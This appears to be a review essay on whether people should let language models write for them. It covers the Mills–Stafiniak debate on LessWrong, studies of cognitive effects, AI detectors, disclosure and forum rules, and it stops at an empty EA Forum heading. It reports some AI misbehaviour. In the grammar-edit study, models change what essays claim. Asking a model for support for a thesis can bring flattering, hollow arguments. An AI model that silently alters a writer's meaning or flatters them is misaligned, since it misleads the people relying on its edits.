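Justis Mills, an editor who gives feedback on LessWrong drafts, argues against letting a model write your sentences in a 2026 post called "Don't Let LLMs Write For You". Stafiniak wrote his defense of AI drafting in reply. According to Mills, anyone who writes about something they don't understand produces a mess until they sort out the underlying idea. The mess is useful because it shows the writer that something is wrong. If the writer gives a vague idea to a model instead, the model returns clear paragraphs but the idea stays vague.

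Mills had recently been tempted himself while revising the abstract of an academic paper on a deadline. The project's owner had encouraged him to use AI, and Claude wrote an abstract that looked good. He rewrote it from scratch anyway, and only then noticed that Claude had included unnecessary details and stressed unimportant points. He showed Claude his own version, and it raised two small complaints. He agreed with one and fixed it in his own words. He is happy for people to use models to find sources and check facts, as long as they check the results as they would check an intern's work.

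Stafiniak replies that thinking and writing sentences are separable, but his comparison with poetry partly supports Mills. He describes a poem's words as a way to explore something that "can only be known through the probing," and says his best sessions with Claude are similar. So both think that putting things into words can produce thought, but they disagree about whether this requires writing whole sentences or whether short prompts are enough.

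One commenter on Mills's post found that the more they thought about a subject, the messier their writing became. The reply was that clear thinking doesn't guarantee clear writing, but that trouble with a draft may still mean the thought is unfinished, and that people who go straight to a model tend to overlook this. If the woman can't connect her sentence about the last evening bus with the one about hospital shifts, she may not have found the words, or she may not know whether any nurses take that bus. A model will join the two sentences smoothly in either case.

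### The MIT study

The best-known experiment on this question is the MIT Media Lab's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which compared students who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google, or with no tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the team recruited 60 students from five universities around Boston and gave them 20 minutes for each essay. The essay questions, such as whether we should always think before we speak, came from a college entrance test. Fifty-four of the students, 18 in each group, wrote three essays while wearing caps that recorded their brain activity.

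The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and struggled to quote from them accurately. The students with no tools had the strongest connectivity and felt the most ownership.

In a fourth session, 18 of the students switched conditions and wrote again on a topic they had already covered. Those who gave up ChatGPT showed more connectivity than before, but less than students who had worked unaided from the start. The researchers call this kind of lasting deficit "cognitive debt". Connectivity also increased in students who went from no tools to ChatGPT, the opposite of what the neuroscientist Adam Green would have expected. Green also told Scientific American that rewriting an essay on an old topic may make different demands from writing on a new one.

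The researchers have been more careful than much of the coverage. Kosmyna says that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can mean that someone is thinking inefficiently or overloaded. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" to the question of whether language models make people "dumber".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study with this design needs about 159 participants. They point out that the original paper reports one of the fourth session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places, and doesn't clearly explain how the team corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data. They also doubt that quoting a sentence is a good measure of learning. The students also answered questions about their arguments, which might have been a better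 measure, but the original paper doesn't report those results.

A student who pasted in a paragraph from ChatGPT never composed it, so it isn't surprising if she can't quote it. The result is better evidence of who wrote the essay than of what writing does for the mind. Stanković and colleagues note that the Google group quoted their essays about as well as the group with no tools, and treat this as evidence against the idea that relying more on tools creates more debt. But the finding is consistent with Mills's narrower claim, because people who search Google still have to write their own sentences.

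### Who thinks first, the person or the model

Kosmyna suggested that the timing of AI help might matter, and a larger experiment has since tested this. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and asked them to make a decision about a civic problem and justify it in an essay. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The essay score depended mainly on how many valid arguments they drew from the documents, not on style.

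| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall of documents, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people did better if they had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored about a point higher, although no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The effect of when people got the chatbot clearly depended on how long they had. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered significantly less of the documents than people who never had it.

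Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end found about as many arguments as those who worked alone, and they wrote less one-sided essays. This suggests that the woman should work out her own case for the night bus before asking a model for objections.

But Zhi and colleagues gave people a subject that was new to them, whereas Stafiniak had been reading about his for years. Their experiment is more relevant to a person who opens a chatbot before forming a view. It doesn't test Stafiniak's claim that someone can do the thinking first and delegate the sentences later.

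Even a writer who thinks one post through may become less able to write the next one. The nearest evidence on lasting skill comes from other tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance in the short term, but people then did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu attributes this to people coming to expect immediate answers and missing the experience of working through a problem. The same could easily be true of writing, but these results don't establish it.

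One commenter on Mills's post compared unaided writing to physical exercise. People need exercise to stay healthy, but that is no reason to take a job loading trucks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every post must be written without AI, but a person who never writes unaided misses the exercise that unaided writing provides.

### How a rewrite can change the claims

Habryka objected to the NATO post on the grounds that a model adds claims of its own through qualifiers and connecting words. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and each student had revised their essay after getting an expert's comments. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to three models and compared the models' revisions with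 the students' own.

The models changed the essays much more than the students had and tended to push them all in the same direction, even when told to fix only the grammar. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons," so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted the "perhaps." It still concluded that America wasn't ready, although the reason no longer supported that conclusion.

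The overall measurement is less clear than that example. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, but a change in style can also shift a text's position. The expert comments covered claims and evidence, so they may have encouraged changes beyond grammar, although the models changed the emotional tone even more when they didn't have the comments. The models were also small and fast, and a stronger model might follow the instruction better.

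Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. In the night-bus post, an edit like that might turn "I waited 50 minutes" into "long waits are common," and readers would lose the woman's only firsthand observation.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. The heavy users' essays were 68.9 percent more likely to stay neutral than essays written without a chatbot. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones.

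The chatbot may not have caused all of this neutrality, because participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more likely to ask it to write the whole essay.

A writer might ask a second model whether a rewrite kept her meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested this check by making a single change to passages on 80 topics, altering how certain, frequent or precise a claim was. Four models judged each passage first with only that change, and then with the same altered sentence inside a broader rewrite. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the broader rewrite, depending on the model. A short checklist of the kinds of commitment to compare reduced these errors by 24 to 76 points.

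Kaliutau tested only models, but people may also find it harder to notice that "may" has become "will" when every sentence around it has also been rewritten. The woman would probably do better to list the claims she cares about and check each one than to ask whether the new version sounds right.

Writers can also miss what a tidy draft leaves out. When asked why it had taken most of a series to notice the problem, the LessWrong user who gave up on AI-cleaned transcripts explained that they already understood the points when they read the transcripts. The user thought the transcripts would have suited "myself from three months ago," but that almost nobody else could have followed them. They were still useful as a skeleton, but the user ended up replacing almost every sentence.

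The main problem was the dictation, so this is weak evidence that models change what people say. It better supports Mills's worry that smooth prose can hide an unfinished explanation, even from the person who dictated it.

### Good prose as a sign of effort

Readers can lose something even when the writer doesn't. The woman could work out her whole argument in a full draft written by hand, then publish a model's version of it. She would have done all the thinking, but readers couldn't easily tell her post from one made with a one-line prompt.

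Mills stops reading much sooner when he suspects a model wrote something than when he sees typos or broken English. He takes clear human prose as a sign that somebody has refined the idea. He accepts that a half-generated post might contain some careful thinking, but says it "ain't worth checking."

Stafiniak thinks this signal was always weak and expects readers who rely on it to reject more and more good work along with the bad. He wants them to judge the ideas directly, by asking whether a theory accounts for the facts, engages with earlier work and is consistent. He admits that this is harder and slower.

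LessWrong's moderators say they don't have time to evaluate every AI-written submission properly. They spend 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting about a dozen, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds per post. If a proper evaluation took 20 minutes, a dozen posts would take four hours. Habryka invited the NATO post's author to go through a day's submissions himself and work out which had any merit.

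Even a weak signal can save a lot of reading. Suppose that a quarter of submissions contain careful thinking, and that 60 percent of those are clearly written, compared with 30 percent of the rest. The share of clearly written submissions that contain careful thinking is then

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.25}{0.60 \times 0.25 + 0.30 \times 0.75} = 0.40.$$

A moderator who reads only the clear submissions therefore does much better than one who picks at random. If models make 95 percent of the careful submissions and 90 percent of the rest clear, the share of clear submissions that are careful falls to 26 percent, and selecting for clarity hardly helps. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows how Stafiniak can be right that the signal was weak while the moderators are right to regret losing it.

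*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines cover letters on Freelancer, a website where workers apply for short jobs. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a letter tailored to each job description, and applicants used it for 16.8 percent of all letters. Before the tool arrived, employers were more likely to respond to well-tailored letters. Afterward, the correlation between tailoring and responses fell by about half, and employers began to rely more on work histories.

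*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more complex writing went with better peer-review outcomes in scientific manuscripts written without AI, but with worse outcomes in those written with it. Editors can therefore no longer use sophisticated prose as a shortcut for judging research. The finding doesn't show that AI made the research worse, since people with weaker results may have relied on it more.

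The old signal was also unfair to people writing in a second language, because it partly measured their English. One such writer commented on Mills's post that nearly all non-native applicants for PhD positions now send letters in the same AI style, so nobody judges the applicants by it. Some of that benefit may not last. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* warns that editors and reviewers may fall back on an author's reputation and institution, which would favor people who already have both.

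Another commenter doubted that Mills could know how bad AI prose is. The commenter argued that when a model writes something good, Mills will probably assume a person wrote it, so his opinion of AI prose won't improve. The commenter thought blind tests were almost the only useful evidence. Mills conceded that some people may write well with a model, but he still preferred to tell everyone not to try, because people who do it badly don't know it and would all assume that an exception for skilled users applied to them.

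### The skill of prompting

Part of that skill is knowing what to ask. One commenter on Mills's post advises against asking a model to find citations for a paragraph, and asks it for background research on the paragraph's claims instead. If the woman asks for a source for her claim that nurses quit when a town cuts its night bus, she may get a weak one. She may learn that the claim is wrong if she instead asks what happens to hospital staffing when night buses stop.

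Another part is judging the answers. A LessWrong user admired one of James Miller's AI-assisted articles but warned him against giving a model a thesis and asking for ideas to support it, because this invites flattery and arguments that only sound good. The user recommended asking for a range of objections and then deciding which are valid. Stafiniak's method also depends on noticing what a model's survey of a subject leaves out. Judging answers in these ways depends more on knowing the subject and being willing to be wrong than on a talent for wording instructions.

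There is little direct evidence about how much skill in using AI improves the writing. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which students who understood AI better and prompted more strategically tended to write better. Those students may already have been better writers.

In a pilot study, 24 students wrote a short essay with no model, with a model limited to three prompts and brief answers, or with unlimited access to a model. Students limited to three prompts used 35 percent of their prompts for major revisions and 20 percent for minor ones. Students with unlimited access used 36 percent of theirs for minor revisions, such as rephrasing and finding synonyms. The limit may have made students use prompts more carefully, but the limited chatbot also had instructions to give only general guidance.

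The graders' scores didn't differ significantly between the groups, but with eight students in each, Christenson and colleagues could have detected only a very large difference. The model didn't save time either. Students took 22.5 minutes on average without it and 30.4 minutes with unlimited access.

*NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students' essay writing with AI, sorts the students by how they worked. "Collaborators" asked the model more questions than "Lead Authors" did, and "Vibe Writers", who generated the whole essay, finished much faster than everyone else. These categories describe students' habits but don't measure their skill, since a student might generate a whole essay because she is bad at prompting or because she is very good at it. To separate habit from skill, researchers could teach prompting to a random half of a group and compare the essays, which neither study did.

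Existing writing ability may also affect how people use a model. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Picton and colleagues in which students who had enjoyed writing before AI tended to add their own thinking to a model's text, while those who had struggled were more likely to adopt all of it. If this is generally true, the people who most need writing practice are the most likely to skip it.

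## Whether readers should be told

Readers can no longer judge from good prose how much thought went into a post, but the writer can tell them. Disclosure means telling readers or editors that a writer used AI, and how. Suppose the woman made her night-bus post by method D and added the line "I wrote ten points and Claude expanded them." People disagree about whether she owes readers that line, and experiments suggest that some readers will trust her less if she includes it.

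### Why readers might want to know

Readers can use the line to decide whether to read the post and what to check in it. Someone who knows that a model expanded the writer's notes may look for evidence before repeating the claim that nurses will quit. Without the line, a reader may assume the writer heard it from a nurse. The line also keeps the writer from taking credit for prose she didn't compose. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives similar reasons for disclosure in science, and adds that a record of what the AI did helps anyone who later investigates a problem.

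Disclosure could also help people who write without AI, because readers who aren't told whether AI was used will guess. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel had five admissions officers at an American public policy program judge up to 100 essays each. A detector had classified half the essays as AI-written. The officers gave markedly lower ratings to essays they thought were very likely AI, but the detector had classified as human about a third of the essays they leaned toward calling AI. The program banned AI, so the officers had a reason to mark it down, but they probably also marked down some applicants who had followed the rule.

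These reasons apply even if the woman is the author. A researcher has to declare a drug company's payment even when she clearly wrote the paper herself, because readers need that information to judge the results. In the argument by Hurshman and colleagues, Professor Jones is an author and still discloses her model's role. If the woman steered the drafting and checked every sentence, she may well be the post's author and still have a duty to tell readers she used AI.

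Disclosing AI use doesn't make her the author either. If she used method E and wrote "ChatGPT produced this," readers would know that ChatGPT chose the words, but not whether she agrees with the post or can answer for it.

### Why a duty to disclose everything goes too far

People don't usually disclose that they used a spell-checker, and most see no reason to. Most of the 271 academics whom Chemaya and Martin surveyed for *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals* (2024) also saw no need to disclose using ChatGPT to fix grammar, but they were divided about using it to rewrite text. Matsubara notes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026) that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript but not when it checks grammar and spelling, and that the criteria remain unclear. These are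 good reasons not to disclose every use of AI, but someone should still disclose that a model wrote most of a post.

The more serious objections are that labels lead readers to dismiss sound work, and that they put honest writers at a disadvantage to those who don't disclose using AI. Decent evidence supports both.

### The trust penalty

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosing AI use reduced trust in every experiment. According to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), students' trust in a professor dropped 16 percent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust still fell when people explained that AI had only proofread their work or that a human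 had reviewed it. It fell even among people who used AI often. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that the drop was smaller among people with positive views of AI.

Some loss of trust is reasonable if a model drafted the post, because readers then have less evidence of what the woman knows. But proofreading hardly affects that evidence, so penalizing it looks like an overreaction, unless participants doubted that the AI had only proofread. Readers may also penalize the writer more than the text. *LLM or Human?* describes an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of labeled and unlabeled texts equally but thought the people who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort.

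People seem to object less to human help than to AI help. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans judged a researcher for delegating part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants rated delegating to the model as less morally acceptable and expected it to produce less accurate results. They weren't researchers, and nobody told them whether the researcher had checked the work.

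Staying silent is risky too. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Let $d$ be the trust a writer loses by disclosing, $x$ the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and $q$ the chance of exposure. Considering only trust, silence costs her less on average when

$$q < \frac{d}{x}.$$

If a writer would lose 18 points by disclosing and 30 by being exposed, for example, staying silent loses fewer points on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60 percent. This doesn't make silence honest, but it helps explain why an unenforceable rule mostly affects people who would have been honest anyway. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that nobody yet knows whether the penalty for disclosing will fade as AI becomes more common.

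### Why academics stay silent

Few researchers disclose that they used AI. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu in which about 70 percent of journals had policies on AI, but only about 0.1 percent of the papers they examined from 2023 onward disclosed using it. The rate had risen to 0.43 percent by early 2025. It is higher in some fields. *Lexical Diffusion* counted disclosures in 28 of 633 articles (4.4 percent) in one ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026.

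Palmer (2026), in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?*, reports that worry about anti-AI bias discourages many faculty from disclosing their use of AI. Palmer also reports that academics who admitted to using AI only after someone flagged their work have faced accusations of laziness and dishonesty. One of them, Dartmouth's provost, resigned in October 2026. The preprint site SSRN removed the articles of Nicholas Polson, a statistician who had used a model to help write hundreds of papers in a year without clearly saying so. Polson attributed the outrage partly to envy.

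But fear may not be the main reason researchers don't disclose their use of AI. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports a survey in which 75 of the 110 researchers who had used AI said they hadn't disclosed it. Of those 75, 60 percent said the use was too minor to mention, 56 percent thought disclosure unnecessary, and only 16 percent worried about how others would see it. Some may have found it easier to call their use minor than to admit they were afraid, but many seem to have sincerely believed they had nothing to report.

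Disclosing AI use may also hurt some writers more than others. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 2.5 percent of articles from early 2025, mostly from regions where English isn't the main language. If readers penalize disclosure in general, they will mostly penalize second-language writers who were open about getting help.

### Readers and writers disagree

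In August 2025 Fang and colleagues asked each of 727 Americans to imagine one case as either the reader or the writer of an AI-assisted text, and to say whether disclosure was necessary. Writers had 79.7 percent lower odds of saying yes than readers. If 60 of 100 readers said yes, about 23 of 100 writers would.

Fang and colleagues present this as a general gap, but it depends heavily on how the writer used the AI. Their statistical model estimates the gap for a writer who let the AI take the lead, and includes a separate term for writers who steered it toward a goal. Combining the two coefficients gives the ratio of writers' odds to readers' odds in each case:

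$$\text{AI led: } e^{-1.593} \approx 0.20, \qquad \text{writer steered: } e^{-1.593+1.547} \approx 0.96.$$

On these estimates, the gap therefore almost disappears when the writer steered. Readers thought disclosure was less necessary in that case, and writers, if anything, thought it was more necessary. The two groups disagree most about posts like the one made by method E, where readers would learn the most from a label.

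People also wanted disclosure more when the writer had used the AI's text directly, and when the writer couldn't have produced something similar alone. The writer's effort made no significant difference. The NATO post's author defended it partly by citing his three hours of drafting, but on this evidence, hard work doesn't excuse someone from disclosing.

The purpose of the text made no significant difference either, whether it was a job application, a tutorial or a casual blog post. This is surprising, since conventions about ghostwriting vary so much between kinds of text. But the researchers planned their sample to detect effects about four times as large as the differences they found here, so they could easily have missed a modest one.

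### Three tiers of disclosure

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, propose a middle position between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing. As Mirończuk summarizes it, a researcher must disclose AI use that is "intentional and substantial," meaning that the AI produced evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions, or directly shaped the text. Disclosure is optional for editing, finding references, brainstorming and getting feedback on existing ideas. It is unnecessary for incidental uses, such as accepting a suggested phrase. The tiers are meant for research, but they would probably apply to the woman's post as follows:

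| Method | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| A: types, spell-checks | Unnecessary |
| B: dictates, model tidies | Unnecessary or optional |
| C: writes, model rewrites | Optional or mandatory |
| D: ten points, model expands, she edits | Mandatory |
| E: one-line prompt, pastes | Mandatory |

The tiers handle the spell-check objection well, and they cover a writer who puts a model's analysis into her own words, which LessWrong's labeling rule misses. They help least with C, because a rewrite counts both as editing, where disclosure is optional, and as directly shaping the text, where disclosure is mandatory. If the model changed "may" to "will," readers would have good reason to want disclosure to be mandatory.

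### A warrant as well as a label

Mirończuk (October 2026) argues that disclosure only documents what a model did, and that authors also need a warrant for their claims. A contributor has this warrant if they can understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of the work. The practical test is whether the contributor can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification.

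He distinguishes routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which a person relies on a model's output to decide what to claim or why. The same request can be either. Asking for a list of possible references is routine if the researcher then assesses each one, but cognitive if she lets the list determine which sources count. Cognitive delegation is acceptable as long as she evaluates the result properly, even if she couldn't have produced it from scratch.

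The woman's statement that Claude expanded her ten points is true whether or not she checked the claim that nurses will quit. But she is justified in making that claim, which Claude added, only if she checked it and can explain what she learned.

Mirończuk doesn't want authors to have to fill in another statement. A statement would prove little anyway, as the EA Forum's moderators learned from low-effort posts before they changed the site's disclosure rule. Readers can best test a warrant by asking questions. But a warrant doesn't replace the label, because a reader like Nick Laing would still want to know whose words he was reading.

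### Labels that describe what the AI did

A more specific label would at least give readers something to ask about. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) calls the usual statement that an author used AI "often true but weak" because it doesn't distinguish correcting spelling from shaping an argument. Xexéo proposes that writers describe separate facets of the AI's role, either for a whole document or for a single paragraph. The core facets are Form, Generation and Evaluation (how the writer reviewed the output). A longer version adds Intent, Control and Traceability (including whether prompts and earlier drafts are available).

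Describing the facets separately shows combinations that a single scale of AI use would hide. A passage can be AI-generated but fully reviewed, or have a complete record of prompts that nobody evaluated. In the spirit of this proposal, the woman might write: "Claude wrote the connecting sentences and suggested the argument about nurses. I checked the timetable and called the hospital. My notes are available on request."

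That label is far more useful than "AI-assisted," but readers might trust her less if she uses it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how 40 people responded to news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed version. Participants checked sources more often with either kind of disclosure, and most often with the detailed one. Careful readers should check sources, so the disclosures partly worked as intended. With only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line version.

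Detailed disclosure also takes time. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that an ordinary writing project can involve hundreds of prompts, and predicts that some otherwise honest researchers will stop disclosing if they have to find, redact and organize them all. A form such as DAISY can make a description easier to write. But in workshops that DAISY's designers held with 11 people for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), participants often described disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody verifies it.

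### How researchers test detectors

AI detectors offer some verification, but they can flag human text (a false positive) or miss AI text (a false negative). To measure false positives, researchers need text that was certainly written by people, so they often use writing from before ChatGPT.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors from the same company on 20,100 web pages from 2019 to 2021. The commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged two pages as AI-generated. The free model flagged 1,593, or 8 percent, even though the researchers had set it to flag only 1 percent of human text in a standard test set. A detector's error rate on a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on other text.

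Isley and colleagues checked two commercial detectors on applications from before ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.3 percent of applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8 percent. The rates were much higher when the researchers also counted essays that the detectors labeled as a mixture of human and AI text. In 2022 Pangram gave one of the two labels to 2.8 percent of essays. Each applicant submitted about five, so if the errors were independent, the share of applicants with at least one would be

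$$1-(1-0.028)^5 \approx 0.13.$$

The actual share was 11.9 percent. The same reasoning applies to forums, where a detector that wrongly flags one human post in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging someone who writes 50 posts at least once.

### Second-language writers and the 61 percent figure

People who distrust AI detectors often cite a result from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2 percent of these essays as AI-written, compared with about 5 percent of 88 essays by American eighth graders.

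Liang and colleagues traced the problem to perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

Predictable text has low perplexity, and so does much AI text. People with a limited English vocabulary also tend to write predictable sentences, so detectors that relied on perplexity misclassified their writing as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate at which detectors flagged them as AI-generated fell to 11.8 percent.

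The figure was a fair warning in 2023, but it doesn't describe today's leading detectors. Most of the seven detectors tested were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues warned that newer ones might perform differently. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. Applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than many forum users, so this doesn't rule out more false flags for weaker writers.

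Bad detectors are still easy to find. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Their false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review, gives a median false-positive rate of 55.7 percent for non-native students across six studies, but detectors vary so much that the median is a poor guide to any particular one.

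*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Many forum comments are that short, though the woman's 800-word post is not. The paper also raises the concern that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

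### Edited text

Detectors are much less useful for the cases people argue about most. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and had Google's Gemini either rewrite each one lightly or write a new one from the article. The detectors flagged these shares:

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
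| Light AI rewrite of the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84% |

*ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study of letters to a medical journal with a similar result. Detectors classified at least 97 percent of the original letters as human but flagged 75 to 85 percent after ChatGPT polished them.

Karr and colleagues describe flags on light rewrites as a false-positive risk, but the detectors aren't exactly wrong, since a model did choose some of the words. Detectors can provide evidence about who composed a text, but not about who came up with its ideas. If the woman wrote all 800 words herself and had a model rewrite them (method C), a flag would be correct about the prose but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that she hadn't done the thinking.

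Newer detectors, such as *EditLens*, are designed to estimate how much editing took place. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) tested two versions of EditLens, which distinguished human text from AI-edited text with 88 and 93 percent accuracy. They were only 66 and 78 percent accurate at distinguishing AI-edited text from AI-generated text, where guessing would be right half the time.

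When a writer admits to some AI use but not to drafting, a detector's score may not show whether the writer is telling the truth. Palmer reports that in August 2026 a student newspaper ran an opinion piece by the Berkeley mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova through the AI detector Pangram, which rated it 33 percent AI-generated. Stankova said that AI had only helped with editing and that she had spent 80 hours on the piece. The score fits her account, but it would also fit if a model had drafted a third of the text.

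In Karr's experiment, software that disguises AI text got nearly all of it past both detectors, which gives dishonest writers another advantage. A student who openly has a model polish her own essay may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who generates an essay and disguises it. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions never treat a detector's score as proof of misconduct. They also recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the writer to explain the work. A forum moderator could ask the woman for her ten points and ask how she knows that nurses will quit.

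## Where forums, newspapers and universities have drawn the line

A moderator who doubts a single post can ask the person who published it, but a site or newspaper with hundreds of contributors needs a rule that strangers can follow and somebody can enforce. LessWrong, the EA Forum, several newspapers and Dartmouth College have all had to apply such rules since 2025. The rules mostly cover who chose the words and whether the writer admits it, and seldom decide who the author is.

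### LessWrong's sixteen minutes

The 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let established users publish text they had written with a model if they added significant value beyond what the model produced and vouched for everything in it. The text also had to be of high quality and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. Users couldn't include information they hadn't verified or didn't understand. First-time writers couldn't submit any AI text.

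Under the guideline of at least one minute per 50 words, the woman would spend at least 16 minutes on her 800-word post about the night bus. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she could read it three times in ten minutes and edit for the other six, leaving little time to check the timetable and call the hospital.

These conditions resemble the endorsement argument but also require some effort. A commenter thought they were too easy to meet, since someone could type a vague request for an essay, proofread the result and apparently comply. The reply was that such an essay would almost certainly fail because of its style, but a person can also tell the model to avoid that style. The condition that the writer add significant value should still rule the essay out, but nobody can tell from a finished post how much the writer added.

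Moderators can't see how long someone worked or what they verified, either. They can see style, so in practice they mostly enforced the style condition. The moderator who announced the next version of the rules, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, wrote that this condition had made the policy a "de-facto ban" on using models. He admitted that the site had enforced the ban fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently on existing users." He called this bad and blamed it on how the moderators had set up their system.

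The 2025 policy also has rules for AI agents (programs that can use the site by themselves), which are still in force. An agent may be a coauthor, but the primary author must be someone with an existing human account who puts substantial thought and time into the post and vouches for it. The only exception is for an agent with little-known information that it believes would greatly improve humanity's prospects. Forums rarely define who the author is, but LessWrong does so here, choosing the human who contributes and takes responsibility, regardless of who typed the text.

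### Labeled blocks and automatic rejection

The March 2026 rules classify text by who wrote the words. "LLM output" includes text that a model wrote entirely, a person's text that a model substantially revised, and a model's text that a person revised. It excludes code, text that a model only lightly edited, and text that a person wrote using facts or arguments found with a model's help. Authors must put LLM output in a block whose header names the model. The announcement included an example block containing an explanation of the blocks written by Claude Opus 4.6.

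Under the 2025 rules, the woman could have a model expand her ten points (method D) and publish the result as an ordinary post if she put enough work into it. Now a model-written draft counts as LLM output even after she edits it. The moderators make exceptions, as they did for Neel Nanda's posts, but editing a draft no longer automatically qualifies it for one.

The announced rules don't mention lightly edited dictation, so a moderator added an exception for it in the comments. He was also happy for a model to suggest moving a section earlier or later.

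LessWrong also extended its automatic rejection to established users. Software estimates how much of each post a model wrote, and the site rejects posts that score above a threshold. The moderators lowered this threshold when they extended the rule. The site is unlikely to approve a new user's post that consists mostly of blocks, and it told established users who publish such posts to pay close attention to votes and comments.

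Some readers had trouble with the blocks, which set AI text in a different font. One commenter at first thought that a model had written only the paragraph next to its name. A moderator who worries more than his colleagues about AI text would have made the blocks look like quotations so that people skimming couldn't mistake them for the main text. Another commenter suggested labeling the human sections instead, arguing that AI help will become the default and that stigma discourages people from admitting to it. Writers might well prefer that, but readers would still have to trust them to label honestly.

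### The EA Forum tries disclosure, then a detector

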